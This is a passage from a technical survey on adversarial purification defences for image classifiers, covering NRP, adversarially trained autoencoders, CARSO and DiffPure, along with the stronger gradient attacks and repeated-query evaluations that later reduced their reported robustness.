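In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Naseer, Khan and colleagues removed labels from both the attack and the loss. They trained their Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) without the protected classifier. Its feedback comes from a fixed-weight VGG-16, the general image network that Sivamani had used. The features, written here as $F$, are the activations of the third convolutional layer in VGG-16's third block.

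The training attack tries to move these features as far as possible from those of the clean image. Its objective is the distance

$$\Delta(x, x') = d(F(x), F(x'))$$

where $d$ can be any of several measures of distance. The attack starts by adding random noise to $x$. It needs the noise because the distance is zero at the clean image, the lowest value it can have, so there is no uphill direction to follow from there. From the noisy image it repeats

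$$x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x'_t + \kappa \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_t} \Delta(x, x'_t)),\; x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon\right)$$

with step size $\kappa$. Different noise sends the same picture in a different direction, which is what Naseer and colleagues mean by attacking features in random directions. The formula contains no label, so the perturbation has no code for the purifier to learn.

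Naseer and colleagues chose this layer because its perturbations transferred best to other networks. They suggest that earlier layers respond to low-level detail and later ones are too specific to the classes. At 16/255, perturbations computed on VGG-16 cut the accuracy of Inception v3 from 95.3% to 5.3%. The perturbations also worked on other kinds of networks, such as the object detector RetinaNet, whose score fell from 53.8 to 5.2. Some attacks that use labels did slightly better on classifiers trained with ensemble adversarial training.

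### The purifier's loss

The purifier learns to undo these perturbations by minimising

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{feat}} + \gamma L_{\text{pixel}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}}$$

with $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.005$. The terms are

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \mathrm{mean}\,|F(P(x')) - F(x)|$$
$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \|P(x') - x\|_2$$
$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log \sigma\big(C(P(x')) - C(x)\big)$$

The feature term reduces the same kind of distance that the attack increased. The pixel term keeps the image close to the original and encourages smoothness. The third term, the adversarial one, restores fine texture. Its name refers to a contest between networks, not to an attack on the classifier. A critic $C$ learns to tell clean images from purified ones, and the purifier lowers this term by producing images that the critic rates at least as realistic as clean ones. The function $\sigma$ maps the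 difference between the two ratings to the range from 0 to 1.

The feature term matters most. Without it, training did not converge to a useful purifier. Removing the pixel term made the purifier only slightly worse. A purifier trained to remove Gaussian noise failed against blurred transfer attacks, and one trained on gradient sign attacks did better, but worse than the full method.

The guided denoiser connects its input directly to its output. Naseer and colleagues left out any such connection because it could carry the perturbation past the purifier.

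The purifier was trained on 25,000 unlabelled photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO, which took 28 hours on four graphics processors. Naseer and colleagues compare this with an adversarially trained ResNet-152 that took 52 hours on 128 processors, about 60 times as many processor-hours. Training the purifier requires no labels and no queries to the protected classifier, although VGG-16 had learned its features from labelled ImageNet images.

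### Results when the attacker does not know the purifier

Naseer and colleagues first placed NRP in front of an Inception-ResNet classifier already trained with ensemble adversarial training. The attacker knew neither the purifier nor the classifier, and computed perturbations of size 16/255 on other networks. The strongest attack was the blurred one, which succeeded on 31.9% of images with NRP, compared with 82.6% with the guided denoiser. A single gradient sign step succeeded on 3.7%, about as often as with the guided denoiser.

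These figures overstate the purifier's effect because the classifier was already partly robust. A fairer measure is the success rate of the same strong attack computed on a ResNet-152, which was 47.7% without a purifier and 17.8% with NRP.

The same purifier, with no further training, also protected Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. Here the attacker used a generator trained to fool an ordinary classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent for classification and mean average precision, a standard score out of 100, for the other tasks, all at 16/255.

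| Task | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| Detection | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Segmentation | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

The classifier scored slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Label leaking is an unlikely cause because the purifier was trained without labels or examples of this attack. More likely, the purifier removed nearly all of the attack's effect, and the small remaining difference could have gone in either direction.

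Newer attacks have made these results outdated. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that alters an image's compressed code in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce smooth changes that follow the shapes in the picture. Without using the purifier, the method succeeded against NRP on 77.3% to 93.7% of images, depending on the network used to compute the attack. Seven other attacks in the same comparison succeeded on 36% to 60%. The new method enforces its 16/255 limit on pixel changes only through a penalty, so some pixels may change by more. The changes are visible. In a small study, eight participants took 19.0% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones.

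### Results when the attacker knows the purifier

Naseer and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how they trained NRP and on what data, but not its weights or architecture. This attacker trains a substitute purifier by the same method, places it in front of a ResNet-152, attacks the pair with BPDA, and sends the perturbations to the real system. Against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet at 16/255, this attack succeeded 16.1% of the time with one substitute and 18.8% with another. An attacker who ignored the purifier succeeded 17.8% of the time, so knowing the training method gave almost no advantage.

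That may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. BPDA ignores the purifier's own gradient, although the attacker could have differentiated through both substitutes and so used what they revealed about the purifier's weak points. Such attacks might do better, because *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that, at 4/255, perturbations optimised against one diffusion-based purifier transferred to others as different as JPEG compression, although each had resisted ordinary PGD. That test did not include NRP.

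For the white-box case, Naseer and colleagues added random noise to each image before purifying it. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, accuracy was 73.5% on clean images and 63.0% under a ten-step PGD attack at 16/255. The classifier scored 78.3% and 0.7% respectively without a defence, and an adversarially trained classifier scored 65.3% and 55.7%. But the attack on NRP was mild for a white-box test because it used only ten steps, targeted random classes, and again used BPDA. Naseer and colleagues don't mention averaging over the noise.

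The white-box claim depends on the noise. On their GitHub page, *Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the weights can bypass the purifier if it runs without noise. They provide the trained weights and a script for this attack. Zhou and colleagues later found that NRP lowered the white-box robustness of adversarially trained classifiers.

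The weakness follows from the training procedure, which Naseer and colleagues describe as adversarial training in the input space. The procedure generates new attacks for every batch, but it computes them using only VGG-16, without the purifier, so they do not adapt as the purifier changes. Like the guided denoiser, NRP never trains on attacks aimed at its own mistakes.

### The price of general feedback

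NRP learns which errors disturb VGG-16, and these may not be the ones that most affect the network it protects. Naseer and colleagues did not train a version on the protected classifier's own features, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using VGG-16 instead. Sivamani's rough comparison with the guided denoiser suggests that the loss is modest against an attacker who ignores the purifier. NRP also lowers scores on clean images, by about two points in classification and more than five in detection and segmentation.

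In exchange, the trainer learns nothing about the protected classifier, and the purifier has no labels to exploit. An attacker can still build a substitute purifier without querying the system under attack, because VGG-16 and MS-COCO are public and the training method is published. Using one purifier for many systems also increases the risk, because a perturbation that gets through it and fools one classifier may fool the others.

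## Training the purifier against attacks on the full pipeline

Unlike the guided denoiser and the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), the purifier that Li and colleagues built in 2019 was trained on attacks aimed at its own mistakes. They put an autoencoder in front of a fixed classifier and attacked the two networks together at every training step. Their purifier withstood white-box PGD far better than the guided denoiser, but it greatly reduced accuracy on clean colour images. Later tests in front of classifiers that were already robust were less encouraging.

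### The objective and one training step

Li and colleagues took the formula for adversarial training and moved the minimisation from the classifier's weights $\theta$ to the purifier's weights $\phi$:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, P_\phi(x+\delta), y) + \lambda D(P_\phi(x), x) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation against the full pipeline. The other term compares a clean image with its purified version, using cross-entropy as the distance $D$. Li and colleagues added it because training on attacks alone could lower accuracy on clean images. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for CIFAR-10 and to 0 for MNIST, where the purifier did well without this term.

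For CIFAR-10 the purifier is a U-Net, as in the guided denoiser, and the classifier is a 29-layer ResNet. A training step starts with the attack. The trainer passes a batch of images through the purifier and the classifier, backpropagates the loss through both, and moves each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, the trainer resets it to that limit. After ten such moves the trainer freezes the perturbed images, computes the full loss, and updates $\phi$. The updated purifier has slightly different weaknesses, so the trainer computes new attacks for the next batch.

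With $z = P_\phi(x+\delta)$ for the purified image, the attack uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\delta L = \left(\frac{\partial P_\phi}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z L$$

Like the update of $\phi$, the attack requires only $\nabla_z L$ from the classifier, which the guided denoiser's class-label version already used. The trainer needs it more often, though, because each pass takes ten gradients per image for the attack and one for the update. With 45,000 training images and the 30 to 50 passes that Li and colleagues typically needed, that makes 15 to 25 million gradients. In the 2018 reconstruction experiments, about 100 gradients were enough to copy a small CIFAR-10 network. An operator who wants to keep the classifier secret therefore cannot offer an outside trainer this kind of access.

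Both the attack and the loss use the correct label, which can lead to label leaking. There is no sign of leaking in the results, where accuracy under the training attack stayed well below accuracy on clean images. A ten-step attack on a purifier that keeps changing is also unlikely to encode the label in a consistent pattern that the purifier could learn to read.

### White-box results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

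Li and colleagues attacked each full pipeline on 1,000 test images with the same PGD settings as in training. These were 40 steps with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST, and ten steps with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They also trained a guided denoiser and an adversarially trained classifier for comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD at 0.3 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 |
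|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 1.6 | 89.2 | 10.4 |
| Guided denoiser | 98.3 | 1.3 | 83.3 | 9.7 |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 99.1 | 94.8 | 63.5 | 43.6 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5 | 97.2 | 71.1 | 48.2 |

The guided denoiser did no better than an undefended classifier, while the new purifier's accuracy came within five percentage points of adversarial training's on both datasets. DefenseGAN, a purifier that replaces each image with the nearest one its generator can produce, had 44.0% accuracy on MNIST under an attack that approximated the purifier's gradient.

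On CIFAR-10, the purifier lowered accuracy on clean images by 25.7 points. If every mistake is equally bad, it improves overall accuracy only when attackers have perturbed at least 44% of the images. Adversarial training gave higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so the purifier makes sense here only for someone who cannot retrain the classifier or wants to protect several.

The CIFAR-10 attack was probably too weak. A well-run PGD attack at 8/255 normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about zero, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 0.00% for theirs in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. Li and colleagues' undefended network kept 10.4%, so their figure of 43.6% is probably too high. The adversarially trained classifier faced the same attack, however, so the ranking may well hold. Li and colleagues could not have used AutoAttack,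 which did not yet exist.

The purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at 0.2%, and the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell to 0.0%. This attack searches for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that changes the label, instead of limiting each pixel separately. Li and colleagues concluded that their training gives no protection against Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10. But they set no upper limit on the length, and an attack with no limit should eventually succeed against any model, so the result is hard to interpret without the size of the perturbations. For the same reason, the purifier's 82.7% accuracy on MNIST probably means the attack stopped searching too early.

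Attackers with less knowledge reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 63.5% on clean images to 62.8% under an oblivious PGD attack, and to 60.9% when the attacker trained a surrogate on the full pipeline's outputs.

### Moving the purifier to another classifier

Li and colleagues trained a purifier with one convolutional MNIST classifier, then put it in front of four others and attacked each new pipeline with white-box PGD. Accuracy under attack was 88.2% to 90.9% with three other convolutional networks, compared with 94.8% with the original classifier. It fell to 71.8% with the fourth, a fully connected network. Much of that drop came from the purifier itself, which reduced this network's accuracy on clean images to 79.7%.

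They then trained one purifier with three classifiers at once. The objective adds up the losses, with a separate worst perturbation for each classifier:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L_i(\theta_i, P_\phi(x+\delta), y) + \lambda D(P_\phi(x), x) \right]$$

Two of the test networks were used in this training, so only the other two can be used to measure transfer. Accuracy under attack rose from 90.9% to 93.4% for the convolutional network and from 71.8% to 85.4% for the fully connected one, whose clean accuracy returned to 95.0%. Training with varied classifiers seems to stop the purifier from tailoring its output to the quirks of one. It also requires computing proportionately more attacks and having gradients from three classifiers instead of one.

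These tests cover only MNIST. Li and colleagues left transfer on CIFAR-10 for later, noting that it would involve much more complicated networks.

### Purifiers in front of robust classifiers

An operator who can retrain the classifier can combine adversarial training with a purifier, but Zhou and colleagues found in 2021 that adding the purifier can make the classifier less robust to a white-box attacker than it was alone. They call this the robustness degradation effect.

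A purifier can cause errors that the classifier alone would not make, by enlarging the perturbations it is meant to remove. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly under every change of up to 8/255. An attack within that limit can then make the pipeline fail on that image only if the purifier enlarges the change to more than 8/255. Purifiers can add noise in practice. The logit-trained guided denoiser's outputs had more pixel noise than the attacked images it received.

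Zhou and colleagues proposed two causes. One is that the trainer computes the training attacks without the purifier, so they never adapt to it. Replacing them with attacks on the full pipeline reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. They attributed the rest to the loss. Purifiers usually learn to match clean pixels or features, and this objective does not directly measure the pipeline's adversarial risk, its expected loss under the worst perturbation.

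Their own method, joint adversarial training, changes both. It searches for attacks on the full pipeline in the classifier's feature space, keeps the classifier fixed, and trains the purifier on a loss with three terms. The classification term is the boosted cross-entropy

$$-\log p_y - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the pipeline gives to class $k$. The added part penalises a strong rival to the correct class. If the correct class has probability 0.5, the added penalty is 0.69 when one rival holds the other half, but only 0.06 when nine rivals share it equally. An attacker needs just one strong rival, so this pushes the purifier to widen the margin that matters.

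The feature-similarity term keeps the classifier's internal features for the purified attack close to those for the clean image. The guided denoiser uses the same idea but was not trained on these attacks. The pixel term keeps the purified image close to the clean one. Zhou and colleagues added it to help the purifier work with other classifiers, since a purifier trained only on feedback from one network can produce images that are far from natural.

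The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The protected classifier was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

| Purifier | Training feedback from the protected classifier | Training attacks pass through the purifier | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.10 |
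| Guided denoiser | Yes | No | 17.36 |
| NRP | No | No | 18.51 |
| Joint adversarial training | Yes | Yes | 43.25 |

The guided denoiser lowered the classifier's accuracy by 26.7 points. Joint adversarial training cut that loss by about 97%, to 0.85 points, but accuracy was still slightly higher with no purifier. With the classifier fixed, all nine results under attack, across the robust classifiers and attacks compared, were lower than those without a purifier. Training the classifier along with the purifier gave slightly higher accuracy than using no purifier in four of the nine cases, but it gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged.

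Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found the same effect in purifiers of a different design. They tested nine defences that run an optimisation on every input. Four weakened a classifier that was already robust, and three of those were purifiers.

One of the three, *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021), learns from the protected classifier. It feeds activations from two of the classifier's layers into a small discriminator, which learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. At test time, the purifier adjusts each image by gradient descent to lower the discriminator's estimated probability that the image was attacked. Hwang and colleagues presented this as a way to boost adversarially trained networks.

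In their retest, Croce and colleagues report robust accuracy, in per cent, for the classifier alone and for the pipeline under two attacks. The transferred attack is generated against the classifier alone, while the direct attack targets the pipeline using an approximate gradient.

| Test | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CIFAR-100 at 8/255 | SVHN at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 49.3 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
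| Pipeline, transferred attack | 56.0 | 32.3 | 62.0 |
| Pipeline, direct attack | 43.8 | 18.2 | 29.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the purifier appears to raise accuracy by 6.7 points if the attacker ignores it, but to lower accuracy by 5.5 points if the attacker includes it. It also made classification about 40 times slower. The gain on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is less impressive than it looks because the classifier there was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues could get above 40% accuracy with standard adversarial training and no purifier.

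### Why the gradient has to pass through both networks

In the Zhou comparison, the guided denoiser, which learned from the protected classifier, scored within about a point of NRP, which did not learn from it. The purifier trained on pipeline attacks scored about 25 points higher than either. The three also differ in other ways, such as their losses and architectures, but classifier feedback alone did not produce white-box robustness.

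The linear model used earlier for the guided denoiser, with weights of size 0.08 and 0.02, shows why. A linear purifier in front of it produces a pipeline that is also linear, with its own weights $v_i$ on the 3,072 inputs. For a fixed training attack that moves each input by $\epsilon s_i$, where $s_i$ is +1 or −1, the purifier's logit loss is

$$\epsilon \left| \sum_i v_i s_i \right|$$

whereas an attacker who uses the pipeline's gradient can shift the score by

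$$\epsilon \sum_i |v_i|$$

Positive and negative terms can cancel in the first sum. Deleting the training pattern leaves every $v_i$ with size 0.03, and their signs make the first sum exactly zero. Nothing cancels in the second sum, so it is 3,072 × 0.03 ≈ 92, which at 8/255 gives the shift of 2.9 found earlier. More gradients from the classifier would not help a trainer who keeps using the old pattern, because the loss on that pattern is already zero.

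Training against the pipeline minimises the second expression. A linear purifier can do that only by making the pipeline less sensitive to its inputs, some of which carry evidence about the correct class. This is one reason to expect a loss of clean accuracy like the one on CIFAR-10, though a real network has more freedom in what it discards.

Training a purifier on perturbations computed only from its own gradient is also not enough. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and then remove it step by step. They compared perturbations chosen to maximise the purifier's pixel error with those chosen to maximise the classifier's loss after purification. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under 20-step white-box PGD at 8/255, with gradients averaged over ten runs. DDPM adds fresh noise at each denoising step, while DDIM, a faster variant,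 adds noise only at the start.

| Fine-tuning | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27 | 43.16 |
| Clean images | 47.27 | 41.41 |
| Perturbations that maximise pixel error | 46.97 | 40.92 |
| Perturbations that maximise the classifier's loss | 51.46 | 47.85 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only the perturbations guided by the classifier helped. The update used no classifier feedback, since the purifier learned only to restore the clean image's pixels. The guided denoiser was nearly the reverse, with a loss that came from the classifier and attacks that did not account for the purifier. The improvement in Liu and colleagues' experiment depended on using the classifier to help choose the training attacks and on having those attacks go through the purifier.

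### Purifiers since 2024

Liu and colleagues' method, adversarial denoising diffusion training, differs from Li's in two practical ways. First, the attack uses a one-step version of the purifier, because backpropagating through a full chain of denoising steps for every training image would be very slow. Second, the trainer reshapes each perturbation to look like the Gaussian noise that a diffusion model expects, by replacing its values with random Gaussian draws arranged in the same rank order.

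The gains were moderate, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning DiffPure, a widely used diffusion purifier, raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 from 48.93% to 55.76% under a stronger attack that used 200 steps and averaged gradients over 20 runs. Clean accuracy went from 89.26% to 89.94%. On ImageNet, accuracy under the corresponding attack at 4/255 rose from 35.31% to 35.83%, a difference of about five images out of 1,024. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger images may need a bigger model and more data, as in adversarial training of classifiers. The test alone took about a week on eight graphics processors.

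A purifier can be trained with one classifier and used to protect another. Under the 20-step attack at 8/255, a DDPM purifier trained with one network reached 51.46% accuracy with that network and 46.09% to 52.54% with four others, including a vision transformer. A trainer could therefore use a local classifier and no feedback from the protected one, losing up to about five percentage points of accuracy in this test.

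Much of the robustness of these purifiers comes from their randomness, which confuses the attacker. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows every random number in advance. Before the new training, the DDPM and DDIM purifiers lost most of their robustness against this attacker. The training raised accuracy significantly in this test too, so it improved the purification itself.

*FlowPure* (2025), which uses a flow model to learn a smooth path from one kind of image to another, shows the same pattern as the older work. The version trained on known attacks did best when the attacker was unaware of the purifier. When the attacker had full gradient access, robust accuracy dropped to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100 for all the purifiers in the comparison, and the accuracy of the deterministic versions dropped the most.

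Some papers also report that purifiers improve robust classifiers. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) reports a gain with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but its attacks treat the purifier's gradient as the identity, so they may miss weaknesses that the purifier itself creates.

CARSO (Ballarin et al., 2025, *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*) is the more serious counterexample. It starts with an adversarially trained classifier. The classifier processes the attacked image, and the purifier uses only the resulting internal activations to generate eight random reconstructions of the clean image. The same classifier then labels all eight, and a formula combines the outputs. The training attacks target only the classifier, so by the argument above the purifier should do badly against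 a white-box attacker.

The purifier did well. The table gives accuracy in per cent against perturbations of up to 8/255. The classifier was tested with standard AutoAttack, and the pipeline with the version for randomised defences, which averages each gradient over 20 runs.

| Data | Classifier, clean | CARSO, clean | Classifier, attacked | CARSO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16 | 86.86 | 67.73 | 76.13 |
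| CIFAR-100 | 73.85 | 68.06 | 39.18 | 66.65 |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19 | 56.32 | 31.30 | 53.56 |

The design has some advantages. A robust classifier's activations should change less under attack than an ordinary classifier's, which gives the purifier a steadier input, and the attacker has to fool several reconstructions at once. Ballarin et al. also chose a purifier with exact gradients so that nobody would have to approximate them.

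The CIFAR-100 row is hard to believe, however. The attack cost the classifier 34.7 points and the pipeline only 1.4, a much smaller loss than the pipeline's 10.7 points on the easier CIFAR-10. A likely suspect is the formula that combines the answers. It multiplies together terms of the form $e^{e^{l}}$, where $l$ is a logit. If the correct class has a logit of 5 in all eight reconstructions and its nearest rival a logit of 3, the ratio between their probabilities is

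$$e^{8(e^5 - e^3)} \approx e^{1027}$$

When a competing class's probability is very small, ordinary floating-point precision rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so a gradient attack can't use it to choose how to change the input. AutoAttack's other loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between class scores by another, so the overall scale of the scores doesn't matter. It helps only if the attack computes it from the scores before they are converted to probabilities and rounded.

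Ballarin et al. checked for this problem. The attack software's diagnostics gave no warning, and accuracy fell to chance or below when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 95% of its range. But such an attacker can replace nearly the whole picture, so the second check would miss a defence that merely hides its gradients at 8/255. The randomised version of AutoAttack also omits the attack that uses only the model's output scores. Croce and colleagues recommend score-based attacks for complicated defences, along with perturbations transferred from other models.

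*CLIPure* (2025), which describes a purifier that optimises each input before classification, reports that its evaluation omitted, by mistake, the computation needed to pass gradients back through the purification steps. It adds that a black-box attack could have revealed the error by outperforming the white-box one. The same mistake in a training loop would be harder to notice, because the purifier would learn from weak attacks and then look robust when the trainer tested it with the same attacks.

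## Generative purifiers with and without the classifier's loss

Gradient errors like the one in *CLIPure* also inflated the early results of DiffPure, the best-known purifier trained without the protected classifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71% in its first tests, but below 50% in later ones, and below 20% if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. DiffPure is the natural baseline for judging classifier feedback because many purifiers that use it also start from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Fine-tuning such a model with the classifier's help raises accuracy, but the gain under strong attacks is smaller than the headline results suggest.

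### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, took an existing diffusion model and used it as a purifier without further training. DiffPure first mixes the attacked image $x^*$ with Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x^* + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; n$$

DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the image, and DiffPure removes a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. After about a hundred steps, the image is clean again and goes to the classifier.

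The added noise is supposed to mask the perturbation, and the model to restore the details that the noise destroyed. Nie and colleagues proved that the statistical distance between clean and attacked images never grows as the noise increases. But too much noise also erases the pictured object, so for CIFAR-10 they stopped a tenth of the way to pure noise.

At that point $\alpha$ is about 0.90 under the usual noise schedule. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can contribute at most 0.059 per value. The noise is more than five times as large, which sounds like plenty. The linear model used earlier shows why it may not be. If all 3,072 weights have the same size, the attacker's changes add up in the score while the random ones mostly cancel, and the ratio of the two shifts is

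$$\frac{3{,}072 \times 0.059}{\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.32} \approx 10$$

The perturbation still moves the score ten times as far as the noise typically does, so the noise can't mask the attack on a classifier like this one. Any protection has to come from the denoising steps or from the difficulty of attacking them.

In its first reported results, DiffPure was more accurate under attack than adversarial training. With WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer classifier, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 89.02% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, had 65.24% under attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93% with a ResNet-50, about three points more than adversarial training.

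One of the paper's own comparisons contained a sign of a possible problem. Replacing the random denoising process with a deterministic one that used the same diffusion model raised clean accuracy slightly, to 90.79%, but lowered robust accuracy to 39.86%.

### Stronger tests

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through a hundred passes of a large network, and storing the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the path by solving a second equation backwards. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice the result depends on the numerical solver's accuracy.

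Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient from a shortened version of the purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the shorter chain of steps fits into memory. The attacker differentiates through this chain and uses the resulting gradient to attack the full purifier. Under PGD with 200 steps and gradients averaged over 20 runs, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter chain.

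They also found that AutoAttack, normally the tougher test, was easier than averaged PGD here. With the same kind of gradients, DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under averaged PGD. BPDA, which treats the purifier's gradient as the identity, was an even weaker attack, and DiffPure scored 81.45% under it. Many papers on purifiers rely on either AutoAttack or BPDA.

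Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient instead of approximating it. They stored only a few points along the chain and recomputed the rest as needed, which takes more computation. Under this attack, DiffPure scored 45.83% with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. Doubling the number of attack steps or averaged runs made no real difference, so this kind of attack seemed to have reached its limit.

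*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) showed that the limit depended on how the tester counted. The paper first corrected several errors in earlier gradient code. In some implementations, for example, rounding could make the forward and backward passes evaluate the network at slightly different diffusion times. With the corrected gradients, ten attack steps were enough to lower DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.05%.

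Then they changed what counts as a success for the attacker. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same image can get the right label on one try and a wrong one on the next. Suppose an attacked image fools the system with probability 0.1. A test that purifies it once will usually record a success for the defence. An attacker who submits it ten times gets through with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

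Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had raised the same objection to single tests. It matters less for a login system, which can lock an account after a few failures, than for a spam filter, because a spammer can send the same picture as often as necessary.

The table lists the CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure. All but the last use a budget of 8/255. The classifiers are WideResNets of two sizes, and the difference in size can shift accuracy by a few points.

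| Tested by | Attack | Label that counts | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Single answer | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened purifier | Single answer | 46.84 |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | PGD, full gradients | Single answer | 45.83 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Single answer | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Worst of ten | 17.19 |
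| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency changes | Majority of 128 | 3.13 |

The obvious fix is to purify each image ten times and take a majority vote over the classifier's outputs. An image that fools the system one time in ten will almost never fool the majority. But voting takes ten times as much compute to run and recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

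The last attack defeats the vote as well. Ordinary attacks change each pixel value separately, and the random noise covers much of that fine pattern. Kassis and colleagues instead optimised smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. They limited LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, instead of the change to each pixel, so the 3.13% isn't comparable with results at 8/255. It does show that DiffPure can't generally restore images whose changes a person would barely notice. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier didn't help either, leaving 0.78% accuracy.

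### Why a model of natural images can be fooled

DiffPure's appeal rested on the idea that a diffusion model produces only natural-looking images and that adversarial examples lie outside that set. Kassis and colleagues object that the denoiser is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. They prove that an attack through the full pipeline works by steering the denoising path. An attacker who can make the purifier generate features of the wrong class doesn't need a perturbation that survives purification. The purified image can then look entirely natural and still show a somewhat different object.

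This also explains why attacks tailored to diffusion purifiers had no consistent advantage over standard ones once Kassis and colleagues had corrected the gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) had proposed a tailored attack because randomness, memory use and vanishing or exploding gradients blocked the standard ones. Under majority voting, DiffPure scored 39.45% against both *DiffAttack*'s method and plain AutoAttack.

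The remaining robustness comes mostly from randomness, as Liu and colleagues showed with their attacker who knows the random numbers in advance. A purifier that draws noise only at the start lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A purifier that also adds noise while denoising kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew both sets of random numbers. The loss rose steeply in the direction the fully informed attacker chose and much more gently in the direction found by averaging. An adversarially trained classifier's loss is fairly flat in every direction, whereas DiffPure's loss still has steep directions that are hard to find.

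### Newer purifiers without feedback

Researchers have continued to build purifiers without using the classifier. The simplest change is to adjust the amount of noise, and *NADD* (2026) proposes increasing it. In tests by Li, Sun and colleagues, each increase in noise made DiffPure more robust but less accurate on clean images.

Another approach protects the parts of the picture that matter for recognition. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, published in 2025, splits the image into coarse and fine patterns. At every denoising step, its method copies the strength of the coarse patterns from the attacked image and keeps their positions close to those in that image. The paper reports better results than most current defences. The method relies on attacks leaving the coarse patterns mostly unchanged, as ordinary pixel attacks do. The smooth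 changes in *DiffBreak* are coarse patterns, so this purifier may preserve them instead of removing them.

*TARO* (2026) ran the low-frequency attack on several purifiers. A one-step denoiser and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model both scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10. *TARO*'s own method, which purifies by optimisation with a diffusion model, was substantially more robust than these and also did better than an earlier optimisation method. Because the attack takes so much computation, the test used only 64 images, with results averaged over three trials. Small samples are a general problem in this research. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that robustness is hard to measure because full gradients take a lot of computation and the purifiers have internal randomness, and that earlier work had overestimated it.

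### Fine-tuning with the classifier's loss

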